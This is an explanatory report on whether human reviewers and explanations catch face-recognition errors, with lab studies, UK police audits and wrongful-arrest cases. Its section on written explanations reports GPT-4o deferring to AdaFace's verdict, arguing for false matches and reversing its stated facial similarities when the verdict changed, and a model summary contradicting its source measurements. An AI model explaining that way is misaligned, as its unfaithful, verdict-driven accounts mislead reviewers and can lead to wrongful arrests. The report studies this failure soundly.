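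The overlap is therefore moderate for missed matches and fairly small for false ones. Over 90 percent of people correctly judged some pairs that were close to the network's threshold, and most people misjudged some pairs that were easy for the network. So fusion could help, particularly against false matches. But these correlations compare people's accuracy with the network's scores, not its errors, because the network made no errors on these photographs. They also can't be used as $\rho$ in the formula above, which concerns one reviewer's ratings, not the average accuracy of hundreds of people.

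Wrong matches are probably harder for a reviewer to reject when the system searches a large gallery, because it picks out the closest lookalikes from millions of faces. A reviewer who can reject most impostors at a passport desk may do much worse with the top candidates from a search of a police database.

### From online participants to trained examiners

Nearly all the participants in the experiments with advice were students, paid volunteers or people recruited online, who had no special training and faced no consequences if they were wrong. Kokje and colleagues cite research in which people made fewer face-matching errors when mistakes had consequences. An investigator who knows that a false match could lead to an arrest might therefore check more carefully than these participants did.

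How well the results apply to professionals depends on the profession. Forensic facial examiners, who have extensive training and may spend days or weeks on a comparison, reliably match faces better than untrained people do, so the experiments could easily underestimate how many of a system's errors examiners would catch. Passport officers and others who check faces routinely have a smaller advantage over untrained people, or none. Many users of face recognition have had no training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used it had completed formal training.

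People skilled at comparing faces may also be influenced by a system's answer. Stewart and Kukucka describe an experiment in which researchers secretly shuffled the candidate lists from a fingerprint database before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. The task is similar to comparing faces because in both, an expert looks for one source in a list that a computer has ranked by similarity.

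Long experience with an accurate system could make its rare errors harder to catch. In Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, participants who had first received a round of entirely correct advice, with feedback on their own answers, relied on the system more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues found weaker evidence of the same effect. When a system started out accurate and then got worse, participants' accuracy on normal pairs fell by four points after they saw its advice, but by only one point if the researchers had announced each change of system. With 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

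## Do explanations help people notice a system's mistakes?

A reviewer who sees only the word "match" from a face recognition system can compare the faces again but has no information about how the system reached its answer. An explanation could supply some, such as a saliency map, a list of concepts or a few sentences about the eyes and nose. If the explanation shows that the match depended on a pair of glasses, the reviewer has a reason to reject the match, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

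### What an explanation would have to do

When a person decides with a system's answer in view, there are four possible results:

| | Person follows the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Correct decision | Person adds an error |
| System is wrong | The system's error goes through | Person catches the error |

A useful explanation makes people follow the system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. An explanation that makes them follow it more often in both cases is merely persuasive, and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time, and a reviewer accepts 90 percent of its right answers and rejects 60 percent of its wrong ones. The reviewer's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 88.5 percent. If an explanation leads the reviewer to accept 95 percent of the right answers but reject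 only 40 percent of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to about 92 percent, but the reviewer misses 60 percent of the system's errors instead of 40 percent.

To test whether explanations help people notice mistakes, a study has to include wrong answers and report the results for them separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice. They acknowledge that wrong advice could have made participants perform worse.

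### Predicting a network from its saliency maps

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether saliency maps help people learn how a network behaves. Their 1,150 online participants first studied pictures together with the network's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map for each answer. They then had to predict the network's answers to new pictures, this time without maps. The usefulness of a method is the ratio

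$$U = \frac{A_{\text{maps}}}{A_{\text{none}}}$$

where $A_{\text{maps}}$ is the accuracy of people who trained with the maps and $A_{\text{none}}$ that of people who trained without them.

There were three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the first, the network told huskies from wolves by the background, which was snow or grass. In the second, it classified leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. These are the shares of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over three rounds:

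| Training with | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Uninformative map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradients | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the huskies and wolves, where its usefulness was 1.34. In that task, a map that marks the snow and not the animal is enough to reveal the network's rule by location alone. The gain was smaller for leaves, where a map marks a region but doesn't show whether the network used the leaf's outline, veins or colour.

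On the ImageNet pictures, none of the six methods for making maps that Colin and colleagues tested clearly beat training without maps. With about 30 people in each group, small differences between methods may be due to chance. Always giving the true label would have matched the network's answer only half the time, so participants had to anticipate its errors to do well. The usual measures of faithfulness, such as how fast the network's score falls as the marked pixels are removed, also didn't predict which maps would help people.

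The HIVE study (2022) used a task closer to a reviewer's. Participants saw four possible answers for a picture, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one. The explanations made people trust wrong answers too, and were too similar for people to reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Colin and colleagues object that studies of this design compare methods unfairly because they simplify some explanations for participants. But simplification should have made the task easier, so the objection doesn't explain why the explanations didn't help.

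### Shortcuts that nobody has named

A cue is harder to find when users don't know what to look for than when it is as large and familiar as snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted cues in training pictures, so they knew what each network relied on, and then tested saliency maps, concept directions and rankings of the most influential training pictures. None of these reliably revealed an unknown cue, and cues without a clear location, such as a blurred background, were especially hard to find. Saliency maps also sometimes made a network seem to rely on a cue when it did not.

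Concept explanations name a cue as well as showing where it is. Colin and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial pictures in which the researchers controlled which attributes biased the network. Some participants received concept explanations, and others received counterfactual ones, which show how a picture would have to change for the network to answer differently. Neither kind helped people identify the biasing attributes better than they could without an explanation.

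### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Most of these participants were not experts in what the pictures showed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, ran a similar test with professionals. According to The Hospitalist, a US medical publication, they recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states between April 2022 and January 2023. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

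HealthDay (2023) reports that the researchers presented two of the nine cases without a model's prediction, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy, and six with one. They randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations for these predictions showed evidence of the bias by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this would have had good reason to disregard the prediction.

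Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline when they saw an unbiased model's predictions with explanations. Biased predictions without explanations lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher when the biased predictions came with explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant. Even if the improvement is real, accuracy was still about nine points below the baseline.

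The experiment doesn't show whether clinicians overlooked the highlighted bones or noticed them and trusted the model anyway. The explanations only marked the bones, so clinicians still had to realise that bone density is a sign of age and that the model might be using age to make its diagnosis. The patients were only descriptions, so a mistake harmed nobody. But the clinicians were working in their own field, and the explanations pointed to the irrelevant evidence.

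The gain of 4.4 points includes the benefit of the prediction itself, so it doesn't measure what the explanation added. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller experiment that separates the two. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 percent to 87.7 and then to 88.5. The last increase was not significant, and because the conditions came in sequence, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

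The 2026 review rated only eight studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. One of these was a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM high marks for trust and clarity. High trust is useful only if it falls when the model is wrong, and a survey of opinions doesn't measure that.

### Written explanations of face matches

Vision-language models can explain a face match in words, describing how the two faces are alike and how they differ. Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, asked GPT-4o to explain the results of the face network AdaFace. They selected 200 pairs of photographs, 50 each of AdaFace's correct matches, correct non-matches, false matches and missed matches.

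They worded the request in three ways. The first gave AdaFace's similarity score and verdict and asked GPT-4o to explain why that verdict was right. The second gave only the score. The third mentioned neither and simply asked whether the two pictures showed the same person. This is how often GPT-4o reached the correct conclusion:

| Information in the request | AdaFace's false matches | AdaFace's missed matches | AdaFace's right answers |
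|---|---|---|---|
| Score and verdict | 6 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Score only | 12 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 100 of 100 |
| Neither | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-4o judged every pair correctly when the request gave no hint of AdaFace's answer. When the request included AdaFace's score and verdict, GPT-4o got 44 of the 50 false matches wrong. In its explanations, it often mentioned real differences between the faces, such as jaw width, but still concluded that the faces matched.

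GPT-4o's reasons changed along with its conclusion. For one false match, it listed eye spacing and nose shape among the similarities when it had AdaFace's verdict. Without the verdict, it listed eye spacing and nose width among the differences between the same two photographs. A reviewer who received only the first explanation would have read a detailed argument for the wrong answer, even though GPT-4o could have given the right one without the verdict.

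The perfect results in the last row overstate what GPT-4o can do. Some of AdaFace's errors occurred because the cropping program had selected the wrong person, which is easy to spot. The photographs also come from a public collection that GPT-4o may have seen in training. On 4,000 pairs from a harder collection, chosen because AdaFace did badly on them, GPT-4o was right 74.5 percent of the time. It correctly rejected 68 percent of the pairs that showed different people, while xAI's Grok-4 rejected only 26 percent.

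Even when a model's conclusion is correct, its explanation may not be. Sony, Jain and Ross (2026), in *MLLM-based Textual Explanations for Face Comparison*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 10,000 pairs of face images, many with extreme differences in camera angle. In one example, GPT-4o correctly matched a side view to a front view, but its explanation relied on facial features that nobody could verify from the two pictures. The researchers report that this happened frequently but give no rate.

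They also gave the models scores and verdicts from specialised face networks. GPT-4o correctly rejected 76.9 percent of the pairs showing different people when given only the scores, and 98.6 percent when given the verdicts as well. The explanations did not reliably become more accurate, though. A model can copy the right answer from a face network without finding the right reasons in the pictures.

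To measure how strongly an explanation supports a match, Sony, Jain and Ross turned each text into an embedding $z$ and computed a likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda(z) = \frac{P_0(z)}{P_1(z)}$$

Here $P_0$ describes how common such texts are among explanations of pairs that show the same person, and $P_1$ how common they are among explanations of pairs that show two different people. The researchers estimated both from 13,200 pairs for which the model had access to the right answer when it wrote the explanation. A high ratio means the text resembles explanations of true matches. But the calculation doesn't use the photographs, so a text full of invented similarities can also score high, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

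### Accurate descriptions that prove little

In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models make the decision themselves, so the same model produced the score and the explanation. In one false match, Google's Gemma 4 gave two different people a similarity of 0.92 and described their eyes, noses and mouths as nearly identical. The two people did look alike, and the researchers judged the explanation specific and well grounded in the pictures, even though the decision was wrong.

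A list of shared features is good evidence that two photos show the same person only if strangers rarely share those features. In an invented example, "oval face, straight nose, high cheekbones" fits both photos in 90 percent of pairs showing one person and in 10 percent of random pairs of strangers, so it is nine times as likely to fit a true match as a random pair of strangers. But a search of a large gallery returns the closest lookalikes, and the description might fit 75 percent of those. It is then only 1.2 times as likely to fit a true match as a lookalike, so the list is almost worthless as evidence, even though every item on it is true.

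A model that both decides and explains can also be less accurate than a specialised one. At a threshold that let through one false match in 10,000 comparisons, Gemma missed 21.4 percent of the true matches, while MagFace, a specialised network that doesn't write explanations, missed 6.2 percent.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. When GPT-4o explains a match by AdaFace, it has only the two photographs and perhaps a score, not AdaFace's weights or embeddings, so its account of how AdaFace reached the match is a guess. The account also compares features such as noses separately, which suits people but is not how AdaFace compares faces.

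*VerLM* (Hannan, Bukhari and colleagues, 2026) ties its explanations more closely to the matching network by feeding that network's embeddings into a language model, so the text can depend on the same numbers as the similarity score. But the explanations used to train VerLM came from a Llama model that was given the right answer in advance. The Llama model described each face separately, then merged the two descriptions into an explanation.

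In one published example of a true match, the only difference mentioned between two pictures of a woman is the level of detail about facial hair, which is a difference between the descriptions rather than the faces. Hannan and colleagues report that human annotators verified the texts, and they score VerLM by how closely its wording resembles those texts. A high score means that VerLM has learned to write this kind of explanation, but it is not evidence that the explanation describes the comparison.

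A language model can misstate the reasons for a system's decision even when it is given them. Doh and colleagues measured how the similarity score changes when parts of a face are hidden, then gave the measurements to three language models and asked for a summary in plain language. They showed the summaries to 61 people, and the one by a model called Beagle got the most votes, about 43 percent. That summary contradicted the measurements for three of the five face regions it named. For example, it listed the right cheek and the forehead as similar, although both had counted slightly against the match.

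The same participants preferred maps of named facial regions to an ordinary heatmap by 78 percent to 12. Some found the named regions closer to how they compare faces. One person who chose the heatmap did not want human-friendly terms if they were less accurate. The survey measured which explanations people liked, but participants did not have to use them to find errors. Most participants were between 25 and 34, and Doh and colleagues suspect that many had backgrounds similar to the researchers'.

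### How to test a written explanation

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a feature it mentions. If the explanation attributes a match to the noses, they can replace the nose in one picture and have the matching network recompute the score. The score should fall more than it does after an equally large change to a feature the explanation leaves out. If a new nose lowers the score from 0.46 to 0.44 but new eyebrows lower it from 0.46 to 0.33, the explanation named the wrong feature.

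Another test is to use the same pictures but reverse the verdict in the request. If the text then describes the similarities as differences, it depends more on the verdict than on the faces. GPT-4o gave its two accounts of the same eye spacing in a comparison much like this one.

Researchers can also test explanations by changing the network and keeping everything else the same. *When, Where, and Why* (2026), a study of models that interpret videos of faces, replaced a model's weights with random ones. Agreement with the original explanations fell from 1.0 to between −0.12 and −0.22, so the explanations depended on what the model had learned. As with saliency maps, this is only weak evidence that the explanations are faithful. The study also found that the patch with the most attention lay on the face about 1.4 times as often as chance would predict. This eases the concern that the model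 relies on the background, but a patch can lie on the face without being the part that decided the answer.

### Where explanations have helped

Developers are in a much better position to notice mistakes than a reviewer with a single pair of faces. They can look at explanations for thousands of pictures, form a suspicion and test it, as researchers did with the watermarks on cartons and the graffiti on freight cars. A misleading explanation wastes only an afternoon of a developer's time, because the test will expose it.

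Maps can also help people who know which cue to look for. A reviewer who has learned that a system depends too much on glasses can check whether the map marks the frames. The husky experiment suggests that this can work well when the cue is easy to see and name. A map would not help with a cue such as blur, which has no outline to mark.

The most useful explanations may be those that directly report the result of an intervention. For example, anyone with access to the matching network can check the claim "Without the glasses, the score falls from 0.46 to 0.31, below the threshold of 0.40." This claim is narrower and less fluent than a paragraph about cheekbones, and the result still depends on how the program removed the glasses.

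Written explanations can clearly reveal that a model has compared the wrong faces. Estrada-Real and colleagues found such errors in photographs with several people, and they were visible in the explanations but not in the scores. When another model received the pictures and these explanations, it sometimes detected the mix-up and overrode the earlier answers. On average, though, the explanations added little. At the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common, the best combination of models had an error rate of 1.08 percent with the pictures and scores alone and 1.06 percent with the explanations as well.

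## What do records of police use show about human checks?

British police search their national database of custody photographs more than 300,000 times a year. According to the Home Office, a trained operator looks at the images the software returns and confirms or rejects a match, and an investigating officer then reviews any confirmed match alongside the other evidence. Police must treat the match as intelligence, which means it can guide an investigation but can't serve as evidence that the person committed the crime. Before acting on it, they must also look for corroboration, such as a witness, a phone record or stolen goods.

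Police rely on this procedure to guard against bias in the database's algorithm. When laboratory tests showed that the algorithm returned more wrong candidates for some demographic groups, the Home Office replied that police were confident their training and practices protected the public from the bias.

The operator and the investigator both compare faces in the same two pictures the algorithm used. Only corroboration brings in other information. Suppose (all the numbers are invented) that the software returns 100 wrong candidates and the operator rejects 80. The remaining 20 are the closest lookalikes, so the investigator might reject only six, leaving 14 instead of the four that would remain if the investigator also rejected 80 percent. If corroboration exposes 95 percent of those 14, fewer than one remains. If officers skip corroboration in half the cases, about seven remain.

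### What the inspectors found

The Home Secretary asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) to examine how well the safeguards work. Inspectors visited seven police forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, and HMICFRS published its report, *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, that November. "Retrospective" searches use pictures from past events rather than live camera footage.

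The report, quoted by the radio station LBC in *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, found that experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match. Less experienced ones often understood this less well, and some did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took "inappropriate investigative action". According to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, less experienced investigators are also more likely to request searches, so the officers who most often receive a match are the ones most likely to misunderstand it.

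The Home Office published a survey of 779 database users at the same time. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year, and about a third did not know that a match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. The respondents were 13 percent of eligible users, so they may not be typical. Most of the existing guidance and training was written for people with access to the database, so investigators who only receive the results may know less.

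Audits should catch misuse, and each force must examine one percent of its search records. LBC reports these figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces:

| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
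| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of these 43 forces had clearly met the requirement. Some of the 22 may have done the audits without reporting them properly. But even if every force complied, the audits would be a weak way to find rare errors. If ten of 300,000 searches in a year led to a wrongful arrest, a random audit of one percent of searches would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one of those ten.

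Some problems began before anyone reviewed a candidate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's coverage, auditors found that users had submitted blurred images and images with several faces. Inspectors also found that custody photographs police should have deleted were still searchable. A search can therefore return someone in those photographs as the closest lookalike.

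The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, had found similar weaknesses. Its *Facial recognition in policing* describes mixed results from audits of five forces, with significant improvements still needed. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 fully and 14 in part. Greater Manchester Police received a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what.

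The ICO then audited London's Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the ICO made 18 recommendations on retrospective searches and 11 on live cameras. All three that it marked as urgent concerned retrospective searches, the older and less visible use, although live cameras have drawn more public controversy. The ICO still rated both uses as giving "reasonable" assurance, but that rating concerns how the force governs personal data and doesn't measure how often a reviewer accepts the wrong face.

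### A threshold raised and then lowered

People also control how many wrong candidates reach the reviewers, because they set the threshold for a match. After the National Physical Laboratory found the bias in 2024, police raised the threshold for the national database. Biometric Update reports that this reduced both false positives and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, then lowered the threshold later that month because of feedback from forces.

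Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 lost few correct matches in the laboratory's test, but it probably lost more in police work, because genuine matches from dark or blurred frames get lower scores than those from good photographs. Police forces therefore had reason to object to the higher threshold. But lowering it gave reviewers more wrong candidates to reject, more of them from the groups the bias affected, and the inspectors later found that the reviewers' checks were uneven.

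Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) that her office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The ICO, an outside regulator, therefore had no chance to question the lower threshold for about a year.

HMICFRS "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. To determine this for a particular arrest, an inspector would need the candidate list, the scores, the threshold on that day and each reviewer's reasons for accepting the match. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the report found that forces are not recording how they use the technology, so a person could become a suspect without any documented reason.

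### How the checks failed in three arrests

Individual cases show more clearly where a check can fail. British police arrested Alvi Choudhury in Southampton over a burglary in a town that, according to Liberty's *Facial Recognition*, he had never visited.

A retrospective search had returned Choudhury's picture. The first safeguard was a visual comparison. Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, later said that the arrest followed an officer's own visual assessment of the footage. Like the algorithm, the officer compared the two faces for likeness and reached the wrong answer. The second safeguard was corroboration, and evidence of where Choudhury had been could have cleared him. But officers arrested him first and, according to Big Brother Watch, held him for nine hours.

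Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a false identity to take money from banks. Face recognition pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A detective again checked for resemblance, comparing the bank footage with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media pictures, and judged that her features, build and hair matched.

Nobody from the Fargo police interviewed Lipps before her arrest in July 2025. The court relied on what the detective had submitted, so the warrant wasn't an independent check either. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer obtained bank records, which already existed when she was arrested, showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December, after she had spent over five months in custody.

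Police made an extra check before arresting Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020. Someone had stolen watches from a shop, and the Michigan State Police searched for a match to a frame from its security camera. The examiner chose Williams's old driving licence photograph from the candidate list. According to the form sent to Detroit, the result was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. So Detroit detectives looked for more evidence, but they did this by putting the same photograph in a line-up of six.

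The detectives showed the line-up to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams, and they used her choice to get a warrant. Police held him for about 30 hours. When a detective showed him the picture of the thief, Williams held it next to his own face to show that they were different people.

### When a lookalike is in the line-up

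A photo line-up tests a witness's memory by placing the suspect among other people (fillers) who fit the same general description. It works best when police suspect someone for reasons other than looks, such as fingerprints or a stolen phone. An innocent suspect then has no particular resemblance to the culprit, so a witness has little reason to pick them over a filler.

Face recognition removes that protection because it searches a gallery for the person who looks most like the culprit. An innocent candidate is therefore likely to resemble the culprit more than any lineup filler does, and a witness with a good memory may pick that candidate because of the resemblance.

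The effect on the evidence can be large. Assume that there is a 50 percent chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time. If a witness picks an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time, the probability of guilt after a positive identification is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 86\%$$

If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness picks 40 percent of the time, it is only

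$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 60\%$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how the same identification can be strong evidence in one case and weak evidence in another. An investigator who doesn't allow for this will count the algorithm's match and the witness's choice as two separate pieces of evidence, although both depend on the same resemblance. A witness who has chosen a photograph may also remember that face in place of the one at the scene, and then confidently identify the same person in court.

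Better fillers can't fully solve the problem, because police would need to find people who look as much like the culprit as the closest match in a gallery of millions. Requiring other evidence before the line-up, as Indiana's law does, is more reliable.

Detroit adopted a similar rule in June 2024, when the city settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. They may hold such a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence links the person to the crime. The settlement also required officer training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

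Detroit police ran fewer searches after the rules changed. The drop is consistent with officers no longer requesting searches when they had little other evidence, but they may also have given up searches that would have produced good leads. The number of searches alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. That would require knowing what share of searches led to the right person before and after the change, and how many led to the wrong one.

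### Why a count of wrongful arrests is not a rate

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, tracks wrongful arrests that followed a false match. In 2024 it knew of at least seven in the United States, and other cases, including that of Lipps, have become known since. These cases show that the error happens repeatedly, in different police departments, despite rules that a match is only a lead.

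The ACLU can count only the errors that become public. Someone whom police release after an hour may never learn that face recognition was involved, and someone who pleads guilty to a crime they did not commit won't appear on the ACLU's list. Calculating an error rate would require a complete count of errors and the number of searches or arrests in which they could have occurred, but many US police departments don't publish how often they run face recognition searches.

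British police have run roughly 300,000 searches, but the number of wrongful arrests that followed is unknown. Big Brother Watch names two cases, Choudhury and a roofer from Harlesden whom police took to court. These two cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has looked for all the cases. Calculating how often an arrest after a match is wrong would also require the number of such arrests, since most searches don't lead to one.

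### Eight wrong alerts in Western Australia

Even with complete counts, the choice of denominator matters. In a police trial of live cameras in Western Australia, the system made 905,000 scans and raised 209 alerts, eight of which were wrong. These eight errors give two very different percentages:

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a scan lead to a wrong alert? | 8 / 905,000 | 0.0009% |
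| How often is an alert wrong? | 8 / 209 | 3.8% |

The first figure, about one in 113,000, matters to a member of the public deciding whether to worry about walking past the camera, and to a government weighing the total burden on passers-by. It isn't exactly a risk per person, since the same person may pass the camera several times. The second figure, about one in 26, matters to an officer deciding how to approach someone after an alert. An officer who remembered only the first figure would be far too confident in the alert.

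The second figure also depends on how many wanted people walk past. If the same cameras had scanned a crowd with a tenth as many wanted people, they would have produced about 20 correct alerts instead of 201. With the same eight wrong alerts, 28 percent of the alerts would have been wrong, although a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged would have been the same.

POST reports that the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were wrong. That is about 0.5 percent of alerts and, according to the force, 0.0003 percent of the faces scanned. Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 scans, but an officer there would also need the number of alerts to judge how far to trust one.

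None of these percentages measures how well officers check alerts. Officers may let a person walk on because they recognise at once that the alert is wrong, or they may stop and search the person. To evaluate the human check, a force has to record what officers did after each wrong alert. The percentages also leave out wanted people whom the cameras missed.

### What police gain

Police report substantial benefits. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, live cameras in London led to more than 1,300 arrests of wanted people between January 2024 and September 2025. Police also used retrospective searches to identify 127 suspects in the riots of August 2024. Within ten minutes of starting one search, police identified a man who had assaulted a vulnerable woman in her home, and they arrested him within a day. One burglar whom police identified this way admitted to burgling 79 properties.

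The Home Office's older *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications typically took minutes with face recognition and around 14 days without it. Face recognition can also improve privacy. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* notes that police have less need to publish pictures of suspects in the media when a search can identify them.

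In some of these cases, speed probably protected people from further harm. But officials chose the examples because they went well, and police might have solved some of them by other means. Also, not every arrest leads to a conviction. In POST's figures for London, 2,067 correct alerts led to 962 arrests, which is less than half. Some of the other alerts may still have been useful, for example when officers checked that a sex offender was complying with a court order.

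HMICFRS found that forces generally could not show that retrospective face recognition searches had improved their performance, because they did not collect enough information about the results. Two forces made more than 25,000 requests in a year while several made fewer than 1,000, but without data on outcomes nobody can tell whether some forces search too much or others too little. Measuring the benefit would require comparing similar investigations with and without face recognition.

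The available figures for retrospective searches also measure different things. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports that, according to the inspectors, 74 percent of searches returned at least one possible match. In Scotland, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 57 positive matches or leads from 3,813 searches of the national database, or 1.5 percent. The first figure appears to count what the software returned, and the second what remained after people reviewed it.

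If so, reviewers reject most candidates, which would count in favour of the human check. But the figures come from different forces and probably different periods, and neither shows how many of the leads they kept were correct. Brian Plastow, the Scottish commissioner, doubts police claims about accuracy. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes him as saying that police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework".

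HMICFRS recommends that police chiefs decide by the end of 2027 what information forces must collect about their searches. A useful record would include the probe image, the candidates and their scores, each reviewer's decision, the corroborating evidence and the eventual outcome. West Yorkshire Police already manages such cases with software that the inspectors singled out as effective.

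## How can knowledge of a network's features improve human oversight?

At each stage, from choosing the software to investigating an error, who could use what researchers know about a network's features, and has anyone tested whether it helps?

### Before use

An auditor who suspects that a face network relies too much on glasses could take a million pairs of photographs, each showing two different people without glasses, and use an image editor to add the same heavy frames to both faces. Suppose that ten pairs score above the match threshold before the edit and 400 do afterwards (invented numbers). Two more tests would help explain the increase. The first gives the two people different frames. If false matches rise just as much, the cause is probably that the frames hide part of the eyes, not that they look alike. The second gives both faces a detail that should not matter, such as a small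 plaster on the cheek, to measure how much any edit changes the scores.

If identical glasses frames are the cause, the developer can retrain the network, or the police can set a higher threshold for pairs in which both people wear glasses. After either change, the auditor has to retest the other cues, because correcting for one cue can strengthen the effect of another.

The threshold needs similar checks for each demographic group and each level of picture quality, but these require many people. If a test finds no false alarms in $n$ independent searches, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). With 60 people, the number of Black women in the UK tests, that upper limit is 5 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 people, or about 54,000 for six groups at three levels of quality. Auditors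 will usually have to accept wider margins, and should report them.

Researchers have run many tests of single cues, but only on networks. These tests show what changes a score, but they don't measure whether agencies that run them later make fewer wrongful identifications.

### When someone submits a picture

A network computes an embedding for any picture, even a poor one. After a face recognition search with a grainy photograph of a hooded, partly hidden face, police in the United States arrested Christopher Gatlin for an assault he did not commit, and he spent 17 months in jail. According to the Federation of American Scientists, nobody could have expected a reliable identification from that picture, and police had no corroborating evidence.

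Software could reject blurred or low-resolution pictures. A written rule against them is weaker than an automatic check, since British auditors found blurred images among users' submissions. The limits on blur and resolution that Bhatta and colleagues propose would not catch a sharp photograph of a face under a hood. A program could also make several versions of a picture, with slightly different cropping and brightness, and compute an embedding of each. If the embeddings lie far apart, the similarity score depends heavily on details unrelated to the person.

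The Federation of American Scientists has proposed tools that signal when a result is unreliable. The experiments with blurred and shrunken pictures involved only networks, so they can show where to set the limit for a particular algorithm, but not how investigators would react to a refusal. Some might look for a better frame, while others might sharpen the picture with an image generator, which could add false facial details. Refusals also lose some correct leads, so police are likely to object to a strict limit, as they did to a higher threshold.

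### Judging before seeing the answer

Several experiments have tested whether people should commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw a diagnostic network's results together with the X-ray. The others recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the network's results and could then revise it.

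Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the network's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnoses. Since the network was more accurate than the radiologists, they lost accuracy by ignoring it. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the network. Diagnosing first took no more time overall. The study had 19 participants split between two procedures, so it could have missed smaller differences.

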